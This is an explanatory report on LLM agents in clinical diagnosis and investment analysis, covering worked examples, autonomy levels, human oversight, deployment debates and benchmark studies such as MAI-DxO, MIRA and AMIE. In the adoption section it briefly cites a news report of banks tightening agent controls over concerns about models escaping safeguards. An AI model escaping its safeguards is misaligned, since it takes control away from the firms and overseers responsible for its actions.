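# LLM agents in medical diagnosis and financial analysis: the evidence, and what assurance and oversight would require

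## What these agents do in clinics and investment firms

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write code. An LLM agent is an LLM that works through a task in several steps, choosing and using tools that can, for example, search a patient's record, order a blood test or sell shares. Researchers have built agents that question a patient and propose a diagnosis, and others that read company accounts and place trades. It is still an open question how much of a doctor's or an analyst's work agents should do, and what testing, supervision and law that would require.

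### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes a question and returns text. If a doctor types in a patient's symptoms, the chatbot lists possible diagnoses and the doctor does everything else.

An agent runs a loop around the same kind of model. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, then writes a plan and a request to one of the tools in a format that ordinary software can carry out. The software runs the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. The loop continues until the model's output indicates that the task is complete or the loop reaches a limit on steps or cost. The model itself only produces text, so it can act only through the software around it and the permissions people have given that software.

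Many products are called agentic but don't choose their own steps. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reserves the term for systems that work out their own approach to a task, pick their own tools and judge when to ask a person. He notes that older rules-based workflows are now called agentic too. In a short review, Ardic (2026) makes a similar distinction between clinical agents and conventional clinical decision support (software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice but leaves the decision to the clinician). The agents go further because they plan towards a goal, use tools and adapt to what they find.

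Older software tools in both fields each did one job. A hospital's sepsis alarm turns a fixed set of measurements into a risk score. A conventional trading model, as *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes it, uses past data to predict a price or return. Other software or a person then acts on the prediction. Such tools are fairly easy to test because each produces one output to compare with one outcome. An agent can take different steps on the same case on different days, so a tester has to check the steps as well as the answer.

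Agents have become practical because models can now carry out long tasks. Mills cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In March 2024, the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, succeeding about half the time. By February 2026, they could complete 12-hour tasks at the same success rate. Researchers use this rate as a benchmark, but it would be too low for an emergency department.

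### A patient with abdominal pain

MIRA is a research agent that works in a simulated hospital. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, it chooses among more than 85,000 options across eleven tools while a second AI plays the patient. The steps below resemble MIRA's and follow an invented patient, a 71-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department with severe abdominal pain. A clot is blocking the artery that feeds her bowel, a rare condition that often kills unless doctors treat it within hours.

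1. The agent reads her record. It finds an irregular heartbeat, which can produce clots, and a prescription for a blood thinner, which makes a clot less likely. An error can enter because the record is out of date: she stopped taking the tablets three weeks ago and nobody wrote it down. The agent can also overlook a note among hundreds of pages.
2. It asks her questions. "Are you still taking the blood thinner?" would repair the record. The agent may not ask, or she may misunderstand, or be in too much pain to answer well.
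3. It ranks the possible causes and orders tests. With a blood thinner on the list, gallstones rank above a clot, so the agent orders blood tests and an ultrasound instead of the CT scan of the arteries that would show the blockage. Here the error is a wrong ranking, or a wrong rule for when a test is worth ordering. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes an agent, Decision2Care, that makes this rule explicit: the model produces probabilities, and a separate controller orders a test when its probability reaches 0.5. An auditor can check the rule, though the probabilities behind it can still be wrong.
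4. It reads the results. The ultrasound shows gallstones, which many older people carry without harm. Her blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissue is short of oxygen, is normal, as it can be early on. The agent might misread a unit or invent a value. In this case it reads everything correctly and takes a harmless finding for the cause.
5. It revises its list and decides whether to go on. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a taxonomy of clinical agents, counts maintaining and revising hypotheses among the core skills of diagnosis. The error at this point is to stop too soon.
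6. It proposes an inflamed gallbladder, antibiotics and a referral to a surgeon. A treatment plan brings risks of its own, such as an allergy the agent missed or a dose too high for her kidneys.
7. A doctor reviews the proposal. She sees a tidy summary in which each step follows from the one before, and nothing in it reveals the stale prescription. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, makes her more likely to sign.

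One outdated line in a record carried through the whole chain, though nothing in this story looks like a malfunction. If each of the agent's six steps were right 95% of the time, and errors were independent, all six would be right in 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of cases. But real steps affect one another. A good question at step 2 can correct a mistake from step 1, and an uncorrected mistake at step 1 can spoil everything after it.

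### A company's annual report

An investment fund might use an agent to follow a manufacturer that has no debt and a market value of $900 million. Xia and colleagues describe trading agents as repeating a cycle of perceiving information, storing experience, reasoning, executing trades and learning from the outcome. The agent's work on this manufacturer would fit that pattern.

1. The agent reads the annual filing, which reports an operating profit of $100 million. A note near the back explains that $20 million of it came from selling a warehouse. The agent can miss the note, pick up last year's column, or read thousands as millions.
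2. It adjusts the figures, because a warehouse sells only once. That leaves $80 million. The company also deducted $10 million for restructuring, calls the charge exceptional, and invites readers to add it back. It has booked a similar charge in each of the last four years, so the agent leaves the deduction in. An error here is one of judgement, and two competent analysts could disagree.
3. It values the company and writes a view. Similar companies sell for about ten times operating profit, which makes this one worth $800 million, 11% less than its market price. The agent recommends betting on a fall. Had it missed the warehouse, it would have arrived at $1,000 million and recommended buying. Had it caught the warehouse but accepted the company's account of the restructuring, it would have arrived at exactly $900 million and recommended nothing. The written view can also go wrong separately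 from the sums, since a model can give fluent reasons that do not match what it did. Xia and colleagues call for structured decision logs partly on this account.
4. It sizes the trade. The fund holds $50 million and will risk at most 0.5% of that, or $250,000, on a 10% move in the wrong direction. The agent divides $250,000 by 0.10 and gets a position of $2.5 million. If it wrongly assumes that the shares move by only 5%, the same formula gives $5 million.
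5. It places the order, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. It may send the order twice, or sell so fast that its own selling pushes the price down before it has finished.
6. It records how the trade turned out and uses the record next time. Suppose the shares fall because a competitor cuts its prices. The agent made money for a reason it never considered, and may store the episode as proof of its method.

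A portfolio manager who checks the order between steps 4 and 5 is in much the same position as the doctor. Her summary gives a profit of $80 million, and she has to open the filing to verify that figure.

### Autonomy, oversight and assurance

How much harm these errors can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do before a person steps in. Agents fall into four levels of autonomy.

| Autonomy level | Abdominal pain | Company filing |
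|---|---|---|
| Advise: the agent informs or recommends, and a person does the rest | It lists likely causes and suggests a scan | It points out the warehouse gain and suggests a lower valuation |
| Draft for approval: the agent prepares an action that takes effect only when a person approves it | It fills in the scan order and a doctor signs | It fills in the trade order and a portfolio manager releases it |
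| Act within limits: the agent acts inside boundaries that people set in advance, and refers everything else | It orders routine blood tests, but no scans or drugs | It trades up to $100,000 a day in shares from an approved list |
| Act alone: the agent carries the task through, and people see the result afterwards | It diagnoses, prescribes and sends the patient home | It chooses, sizes and places every trade in the fund |

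The level describes how a model is used, so the same model can sit in any row, depending on its permissions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) instead defines five levels, named for the human's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer), and Mills adopts that scheme for retail finance. The first three roles fall roughly under advising. Mills expects firms to automate most where a task is routine and easy to reverse, which is a sensible rule for hospitals too. A needless blood test does little harm, but sending home a patient with a blocked artery may do harm that can't be reversed.

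Human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, check, correct or stop what the agent does. At the second level, someone reads a draft before signing it; at the third, someone sets limits, watches alarms and has a working off switch. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an unsolved problem of the approver's role, and Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. Ardic treats oversight as a safeguard around a clinical agent rather than one of the agent's abilities. Testing the agent alone therefore cannot show whether the doctor would have caught its mistake.

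Validation means testing whether a system does what its makers claim, with the people and data and in the setting where it will be used. An agent that does well on the records of one city hospital needs fresh validation before a children's hospital uses it, and one that trades large American companies well may do badly with small ones, where a single order moves the price. Assurance is broader, covering all the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Somebody has to keep it up to date, because suppliers change their models and the conditions they work in change too. Mills writes that assurance for higher-risk uses "cannot be a one-off exercise".

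### What the two fields share, and where they differ

In both medicine and finance, mistakes have serious consequences, regulators watch closely, and a qualified person has traditionally checked and signed the work. Both fields also rely on long, messy documents, which are the material language models handle best. For testing agents, the differences between the fields matter more than these similarities.

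Diagnostic questions usually have a correct answer. A scan or an operation can settle whether the woman has a clot, though some diagnoses stay uncertain for good. Financial analysis mixes facts with opinions and predictions. Anyone can check the warehouse gain in the filing, but the multiple of ten is an opinion, and whether the shares will fall depends on what other investors do next. A profit or loss therefore doesn't reliably show whether the analysis was careful.

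Medicine and finance also differ in how long an error takes to become apparent. A missed clot usually does so within hours or days, but a missed cancer can take years, and a patient who goes to another hospital may never appear in the first hospital's figures. A trade shows a profit or loss within seconds, but that number is mostly noise, so it can take years to tell a bad method from bad luck.

A medical error harms the patient physically, and no payment fully makes up for that. Clients and shareholders bear most financial errors, and a firm can repay the money they lose. A single financial mistake is therefore easier to bear, though losing a pension is still a serious harm.

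Financial errors also spread, because trades change the prices that everyone else faces. One patient's wrong diagnosis does not make the next patient ill, although a hospital chain that installs the same faulty agent at every site will repeat its mistakes across the chain. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England warned in November 2026 that autonomous systems could amplify market swings and drain liquidity when many agents respond to similar information. A fund's own validation would not reveal this risk, because the harm comes from what many funds do at once.

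### How far firms and hospitals use them in late 2026

The most detailed figures on finance come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire. About 80% had deployed agents. The survey's categories match the four autonomy levels fairly well, and firms could report more than one. 80% used agents for decision support, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The most common uses were coding and office productivity. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or expected to within a year. The figures are self-reported,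 and the sample is small.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 52% of financial firms were adopting agents in some form, with more than half of those still at the pilot stage. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), which drew on a Financial Times report. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) describes some American banks tightening controls on their own agents. However, Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulator sees firms moving from experiments to deployment.

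Agents that handle the whole process, from reading a filing to trading on it, are still mainly research systems. Xia and colleagues found 80 studies, up to September 2026, of systems that issue trades and have their results tested on past data, in a simulation or in a live market.

There is less evidence about what agents do in clinics. Ardic's November 2026 review finds promising work on diagnosis, workflow and communication with patients, but the evidence is largely technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, and relatively few studies follow patients through routine care. The best-known diagnostic agents are research systems. Decision2Care's developers ran it on 546 past emergency admissions to a Boston hospital. MIRA and Google's AMIE, an agent that manages a patient over several visits, worked with recorded or simulated cases. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence*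 (2026) reports that AMIE's developers want more work before it is ready for clinical care.

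## The arguments for and against deployment

AMIE's developers want more work done on it before it enters clinical care, but others think the use of agents in medicine is already overdue. Some would let agents act alone on many tasks within a few years, some would let them advise and draft while a professional decides, and others would keep them away from consequential decisions until trials show that patients do better. All of them have something at stake, whether an investment in AI companies or the income and jobs of doctors and nurses.

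### Deploying soon and widely

The argument for deploying LLM agents quickly starts from the harm that diagnostic errors already cause in ordinary care. In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimated that 795,000 Americans a year die or are permanently disabled after a missed or late diagnosis of a dangerous disease. They started with about 13.7 million new cases a year of vascular disease (such as strokes), serious infection and cancer, and estimated that misdiagnosis seriously harmed about 4.4% of these patients, or roughly 600,000 people. Earlier clinical studies had attributed 75.8% of serious diagnostic harm to those three disease groups, so dividing by 0.758 gives the total for all diseases. The plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000, and the case counts date from 2012 to 2014.

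Many other patients see no clinician at all. WHO's *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes* projects a worldwide shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, up from the 10 million projected in 2022.

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) draw the boldest conclusion in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work, perhaps much of it, by 2030. Ezekiel Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and his co-authors include Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, and Neal Khosla, who runs a virtual clinic.

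They also argue that once an agent alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, a doctor who corrects it will probably make the results worse. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports the reasoning that if the AI is right 99.9% of the time, people who overrule it will mostly be overruling good answers. The arithmetic holds at that accuracy, because the agent makes one error in 1,000 cases, and a doctor who fixes it but wrongly overrules two other answers does net harm. At 90% accuracy, the agent makes 100 errors, and a doctor who catches half of them would have to wrongly overrule more than 50 of the 900 good answers, about one in 18, before the review did more harm than good. So the claim depends on the agent's accuracy and the doctor's, and also on which errors the doctor catches, since rescuing one patient with a blocked artery can outweigh choosing the wrong skin cream for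 a few others.

The shortage of clinicians is a separate argument for autonomy. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, argue that it creates urgent demand for agents that make decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Alon Bergman said that the number of clinicians limits how much AI can add by assisting them, so only AI that substitutes for them adds real capacity. His proposal would still require an agent to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on every part of the US medical licensing exam. The agent would then work under supervision, much as a new doctor does in residency, before getting a temporary licence for a defined set of tasks. In a rural clinic, it might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe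 without a clinician.

In finance, the equivalent complaint is that analysts can't read everything. An analyst who follows 40 companies with 200-page annual reports has 8,000 pages to read each year, and an important detail, such as a note about a warehouse sale, may be on any of them. Many savers also have no adviser. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's view that AI is broadening access to financial tools and information.

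The case for rapid deployment assumes that agents perform as well with real patients as with test cases, and that they will be used where doctors are lacking. Emanuel concedes to Southwick that only a few of the studies took place in real clinics, and attributes this to the lack of settled rules for approval, liability and payment. The figure of 795,000 is also weaker support than it first appears, because it measures how much harm there is to prevent but not how much of it an agent would prevent. Newman-Toker and colleagues also excluded harm from unnecessary tests and from treating conditions that would never have troubled the patient. An agent that ordered scans for every patient would miss fewer clots but cause more of these harms.

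### Better than which doctor?

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that "AI doesn't have to be perfect to be better", a line from his book that Publishers Weekly's *A Giant Leap* quotes. He is right not to require perfection, since doctors make mistakes too. But it is easy to go from there to requiring only that AI be better than the average doctor, which is a poor test.

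An average hides where the errors fall. Suppose 1,000 people arrive with abdominal pain, and ten of them have a blocked artery.

| Correct diagnoses | Doctors | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery (10 patients) | 7 | 3 |
| Everything else (990 patients) | 850 | 920 |
| All 1,000 patients | 857 | 923 |

The agent is better on average by a wide margin, and it misses four more of the people likeliest to die.

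An agent should be compared with the care a patient would otherwise get. In a town with no doctor, patients may have to drive three hours for care or go without, so an agent somewhat worse than the average doctor could still do a lot of good. Patients at a teaching hospital would otherwise see a specialist, who can use the same software. Wachter expects a specialist using the software to provide the best care available, and calls AI-only care medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and colleagues wrote partly to dispute this, although Emanuel and Wachter had both put their names to the licensing proposal a few months earlier.

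The baseline is uncertain as well. Emanuel told Southwick that doctors misdiagnose patients at a high rate, but that nobody knows exactly how high. An exam median doesn't fill this gap, because it measures how people answer exam questions. The US medical regulator, the FDA (2026), has suggested combining benchmark tests with clinical confirmation before a product reaches patients, which would come closer to filling it.

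The average analyst is also the wrong benchmark for an investment agent, because a client can instead buy an index fund, which holds the whole market for a very small fee. The agent has to do better than the fund after costs, or offer something else the client wants.

### Keeping the decision with a professional

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy in June 2026 that AI should assist physicians and not decide autonomously, and that physicians should oversee any use of it in patient care. The American College of Physicians likewise wants AI kept to "a supportive role in clinical decision-making". Emanuel and colleagues quote this statement and disagree with it.

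The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, gave the reason in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), saying that practicing medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test. A framework that the AMA published in August with the Digital Medicine Society makes doctors responsible for weighing competing risks against each patient's circumstances and goals. This is the best argument for the position, because a correct diagnosis doesn't settle whether a frail woman of 90 should have an operation, and someone has to work that out with her. It is a weaker argument for having a doctor approve every routine blood test. The AMA has left some room for change in its October framework for agents, under which AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, in *AMA*).

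Financial supervisors put more weight on accountability than on approval. According to Professional Adviser, the FCA reminded firms in November 2026 that the business and its senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when they use agents. A named manager can be accountable for a trading system without seeing each trade, so this principle is compatible with an agent that acts within limits.

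Requiring human approval protects people only if the reviewer can spot a bad draft and feels free to reject it. Spotting one takes time, skill and the information behind the draft. A doctor who receives 60 drafts an hour has one minute for each, and won't discover in that minute that a patient stopped taking her blood thinner. A signature always identifies someone to hold responsible, even when, as here, the agent has in practice made the decision.

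Careful review also takes up time the agent was supposed to save. If a doctor needs 15 minutes to write a treatment plan and 10 to check one properly, the agent saves her a third of her time. A one-minute check would save nearly all of it but offer little protection against errors. A hospital that promises both large savings and thorough review should have to show how it achieves both.

Doctors may also get worse at reviewing AI output as they rely on it more. In *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma*, the patient-safety organisation ECRI says it made AI in diagnosis its top concern for 2026 because AI can produce wrong answers that look authoritative, and clinicians who rely on it may lose some of their ability to think critically. ECRI recommends clear policies, training, and a record of when AI informed a diagnosis. Emanuel and colleagues also expect doctors' skills to decline, but treat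 this as a reason to rely on doctors less. If the decline is real, a hospital that wants human review will need to keep its doctors practising diagnosis without the agent.

### Withholding until people are better off

The most forceful opposition comes from National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States. In *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care*, the union objects that there are too few well-designed clinical trials and that makers need not disclose how their systems work. Its bill of rights for nurses and patients calls for mandatory testing and approval before sale, with developers and deployers required to show that their systems are safe. Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare* reports that the union wants hospitals to stop using any AI that doesn't meet this precautionary standard,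 which by the union's account is most of the AI they have.

The nurses' practical objection is that records omit details such as the smell of a patient's breath, her skin tone and her manner. They also fear for their licences if a model errs and neither the hospital nor the software company accepts liability. A nurse's signature could then shift the blame to the person with the least power to change the system. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, notes that the union doesn't reject AI outright but thinks a shortage of nurses should be solved with more nurses. He also reports that one company's AI nurse costs $9 an hour, compared with roughly $40 for a registered nurse, which helps explain why nurses doubt that patient care is the motive for using AI.

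Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, points out in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that medicine learned from decades of work on hospital quality not to confuse a better process with a better result. Much of the evidence for AI concerns processes, such as choosing a test or following a guideline, and often uses simulated patients. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the records of diagnosis and treatment but did not change how often treatment failed. He wants real-world comparisons of patient outcomes before AI replaces clinicians, or teams of clinicians and AI. Okumu (2026), a surgeon in Nairobi, sees the need for help every day but still warns against "premature celebration" in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

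In markets, the argument for restraint is that many firms using similar models could make the same mistake at once. If fifty funds ran the agent that misread the manufacturer's filing and each sold $2.5 million of the company's shares, they would sell $125 million in total, or 14% of the company's $900 million value. Each order would have looked modest in its own fund's tests. The Bank of England warned about this kind of herding in November but did not propose a ban.

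Delaying deployment could harm patients as well as protect them. If an agent in nationwide use would prevent 1% of the serious harms that Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated, about 16,000 people would lose their lives or their health because of a two-year delay. If the agent would instead add 1%, the delay would spare about the same number. Nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth, and waiting will help to settle it only if somebody runs trials in the meantime.

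A rule against consequential use until there is proof of benefit would, read literally, forbid the trials that could supply the proof. The union's demand for testing before sale avoids this problem if the testing includes real patients under close supervision. A randomised trial gives some patients the agent now, and its organisers can stop the trial if those patients do worse. Deployment outside trials should still go slowly, because it can be hard to undo. A hospital that has let its doctors go can't quickly get them back, and Emanuel himself says hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or a cyberattack takes the computers down.

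Delaying deployment does less harm in most investment work than in medical diagnosis. A saver who stays in an index fund for two more years loses little, but a patient whose cancer goes undiagnosed may die. The case for deploying quickly is therefore strongest where people have no doctor, and fairly weak for agents that trade.

### Four questions for the evidence

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts that someone could measure, and the rest to who should bear responsibility.

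1. **Do test scores carry over to use?** The case for speed needs them to. Bergman, who favours autonomy, still wants every hospital to test a system on its own patients, because a widely used sepsis alarm showed that a vendor's good results may not hold elsewhere.
2. **How bad are the errors?** A count of right answers can't tell a missed clot from a needless blood test, or a misread footnote from an order that fifty funds place at once.
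3. **Do reviewers catch them?** The answer has two parts: the catch rate, meaning the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer notices and corrects, and how often she overrules an answer that was right. If she catches few errors, approval offers little protection. If she catches many and spoils little, Emanuel's argument for removing her fails.
4. **Who answers for them?** A patient or client who suffers harm needs someone to put it right, and that could be the professional who signed, the institution that installed the agent or the company that built it. The summary of the Emanuel article by epocrates, a medical reference service, points out that regulation and liability still assume a supervising human. An agent that acts alone has none.

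## Tests on written cases and in simulated hospitals

Most of what researchers know about the accuracy of diagnostic agents comes from tests on past cases. A research team takes a case with a recorded diagnosis, hides the diagnosis, and checks whether the agent can find it. Such tests are fairly cheap, put nobody at risk, and let doctors attempt the same cases. Agents now outperform doctors in most of these comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. Whether they would keep that lead in a working emergency department depends a good deal on how the team chose and prepared the cases.

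### MAI-DxO, a panel played by one model

The widest margin comes from Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), software that has a single language model play several doctors working through a case. For the first version of *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The journal picks these cases because they are hard and instructive.

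1. The agent receives two or three sentences about the patient, such as her age and main complaint. It can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which it may do only once.
2. A second model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case report, including the answer. It releases a finding only in response to a specific request. "Blood work" is too vague, but a request for a complete blood count gets the figures.
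3. Often the agent orders a test that the patient never had. In early trials the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, which gave away that the agent was on the wrong track. The developers therefore had it make up a result that fits the rest of the case.
4. The agent's model plays five roles. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate them. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite, Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests, and Dr. Checklist checks the reasoning for consistency and the test names for validity.
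5. After a debate among the roles, the panel settles on a question, a test or a final diagnosis.
6. Software adds up the bill. A round of questions costs $300, the price of a visit, and each test costs what one large American health system charged for it in 2023.
7. A third model marks the diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

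One patient in the set, hospitalised for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

| Who worked on the cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
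|---|---|---|
| Doctors without reference material | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The headline result was 80% accuracy for the AI system and 20% for the doctors. But o3 alone scored 78.6%, and the three percentage points added by the panel without a budget were not statistically significant. The panel did cut o3's diagnostic costs by about 40%. It improved accuracy more for weaker models, and the average gain across all models was 11 percentage points.

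The doctors also scored their 20% under restrictive conditions. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience, and gave them the 56 newest cases. The doctors could not use search engines, a language model or any other outside source of medical information. This was sensible, because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. But in practice, most doctors faced with a baffling patient would look something up or call someone.

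*Science* published a newer version of the study on 22 October 2026 that deals with part of this problem. MAI-DxO now gets 83% of the hard cases right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with "textbooks and the internet", as the Reuters report in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) puts it. The figure to use is therefore the system's lead over doctors with references, which is a little over two to one, down from fourfold but still very large.

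The new version adds more ordinary cases from emergency departments, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The panel seems to contribute little to that result. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that its gains are limited in emergency cases, and Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, notes that much of the overall improvement comes from stronger underlying models, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The roles still help in some cases. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells one about a patient with weak legs, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone pursued a nerve disease, while MAI-DxO connected the gums with an old stomach operation and a diet almost without fruit, measured vitamin C, and found scurvy.

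Neither version includes specialists, who would normally take over such patients. Nori and colleagues reply that nobody should expect one doctor to master the range of these cases, and they leave open whether it is fairer to compare MAI-DxO with a single physician or with a hospital's whole team. No one has yet tested it against a team.

### MIRA's simulated hospital and AMIE's simulated patients

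MIRA, the research agent introduced earlier, is tested on cases more ordinary than MAI-DxO's and has more tasks to perform. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) built it a sandbox, a working copy of a hospital record system with no connection to real patients. The cases come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A model plays the patient and answers only from the history in that patient's notes. After making a diagnosis, MIRA also prescribes drugs, books operations and arranges admission.

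In 574 emergency cases, each involving one of eight conditions, MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's discharge diagnosis 88.9% of the time. It did best on appendicitis, with 146 of 148 correct, and worst on pneumonia, at 72.4%. Two groups of doctors also worked through 311 of the cases in the same sandbox. MIRA got 87.8% of these right, four board-certified physicians got 78.1%, and a mixed group of six doctors, four of them still in training, got 71.1%.

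One reason for the gap may be that MIRA requested more blood measurements and physical examinations than the doctors did. MIRA asked for about 51% of the blood measurements that hospital staff had taken when treating the real patients, while the board-certified doctors asked for about 28%. MIRA also requested a physical examination more often (97% against 88%), though the doctors ordered slightly more scans. The doctors may have asked for less than they would at work because they were typing into an unfamiliar system, with no patient in front of them. The result is good evidence that MIRA is thorough, but somewhat weaker evidence that it reasons better than the doctors did.

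Ferber and colleagues also tested whether a modified MIRA could identify which patients needed hospital admission, using 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and of blood clots in the lung. It admitted all 38 patients who needed admission. Of the 20 clot patients who could have gone home, it admitted six. Unnecessary admissions are a better error than missed ones, but they take up scarce beds. The result for the 38 patients is less conclusive than it looks, because an agent that missed one such patient in 20 would still admit all 38 about one time in seven.

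A physician reviewed MIRA's work on 56 patients and found no dangerous drug interactions or allergy mismatches. Of 468 prescriptions, however, 11 had the wrong dose and 15 had the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. These rates are low, but pharmacists have to catch errors of this kind.

The same issue of *Nature* carried a test of Google's AMIE, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026). Actors played 100 patients, each over three visits by text chat. Every patient saw both AMIE and one of 21 primary care physicians, in random order. Specialists then rated the care plans without knowing who had written them. They judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits and the physicians' in 72%. By the third visit, the figures were 98% and 81%.

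The largest gap was in the precision of treatment instructions, which specialists found precise enough in 96% of first visits for AMIE and 62% for the doctors. This version of AMIE names the drug, the dose and how long to take it, where an earlier one might have written "prescribe an antibiotic". AMIE and the doctors did about equally well at avoiding unnecessary tests.

The design suits AMIE in one respect, because the scenarios follow British clinical guidelines and AMIE works by retrieving and citing guidelines. The doctors had the same library, but a program can search it in seconds and write out every answer in full. On the harder half of a separate set of questions about medicines, AMIE got 42% wrong even with reference material to hand, compared with 52% for the doctors.

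An earlier version of AMIE had already done well at diagnosis alone. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* tested it in 159 scenarios with patient-actors, and specialists rated it above primary care physicians on 30 of 32 measures. This report covers AMIE's first encounters with real patients alongside the clinical trials.

### Real records, and some weaker results

A study by a team from Harvard and Beth Israel, published in *Science* in April 2026, came closer to everyday practice by using the records of 76 real emergency patients. It tested OpenAI's o1, which was already an old model by then. The model made diagnoses from what staff had written down but didn't choose any tests, so the study evaluated the kind of model used in agents rather than an agent itself. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that 67% of the model's diagnoses were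 correct or close to correct, compared with 55% for physicians. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) specifies that the 67% refers to early cases, when the least information is available.

That is about 51 patients against 42, a modest difference, and with a sample of 76 the model's true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 56% to 78%. The study is still important evidence because nobody had selected the patients for being instructive. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, who had no part in the study, called the model "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time" in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). He sees the open question as how to bring it into clinical work so that care improves. The researchers stress that the model had only text,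 while a doctor also sees and hears the patient. A clinical digest, epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), advises treating such models as an adjunct until someone has validated them on new patients.

Rao and colleagues reported less favourable results the same month in *JAMA Network Open*. The 21 models they tested were strong at naming the final diagnosis but weak at listing the possibilities early on. According to M3 Global Research's summary, the models tend to settle on one diagnosis too soon when several remain possible, and the researchers concluded that the models are not ready to make clinical decisions autonomously.

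The way answers are marked may partly explain how a model can beat doctors early in a case and also be poor at early reasoning. A model can name the right disease first and still leave two dangerous ones off its list. "Gallstones" would be right for most patients like the woman with abdominal pain, and a scorer who checks only the top answer would accept it. The rest of the list matters for an agent because the list determines which tests it orders.

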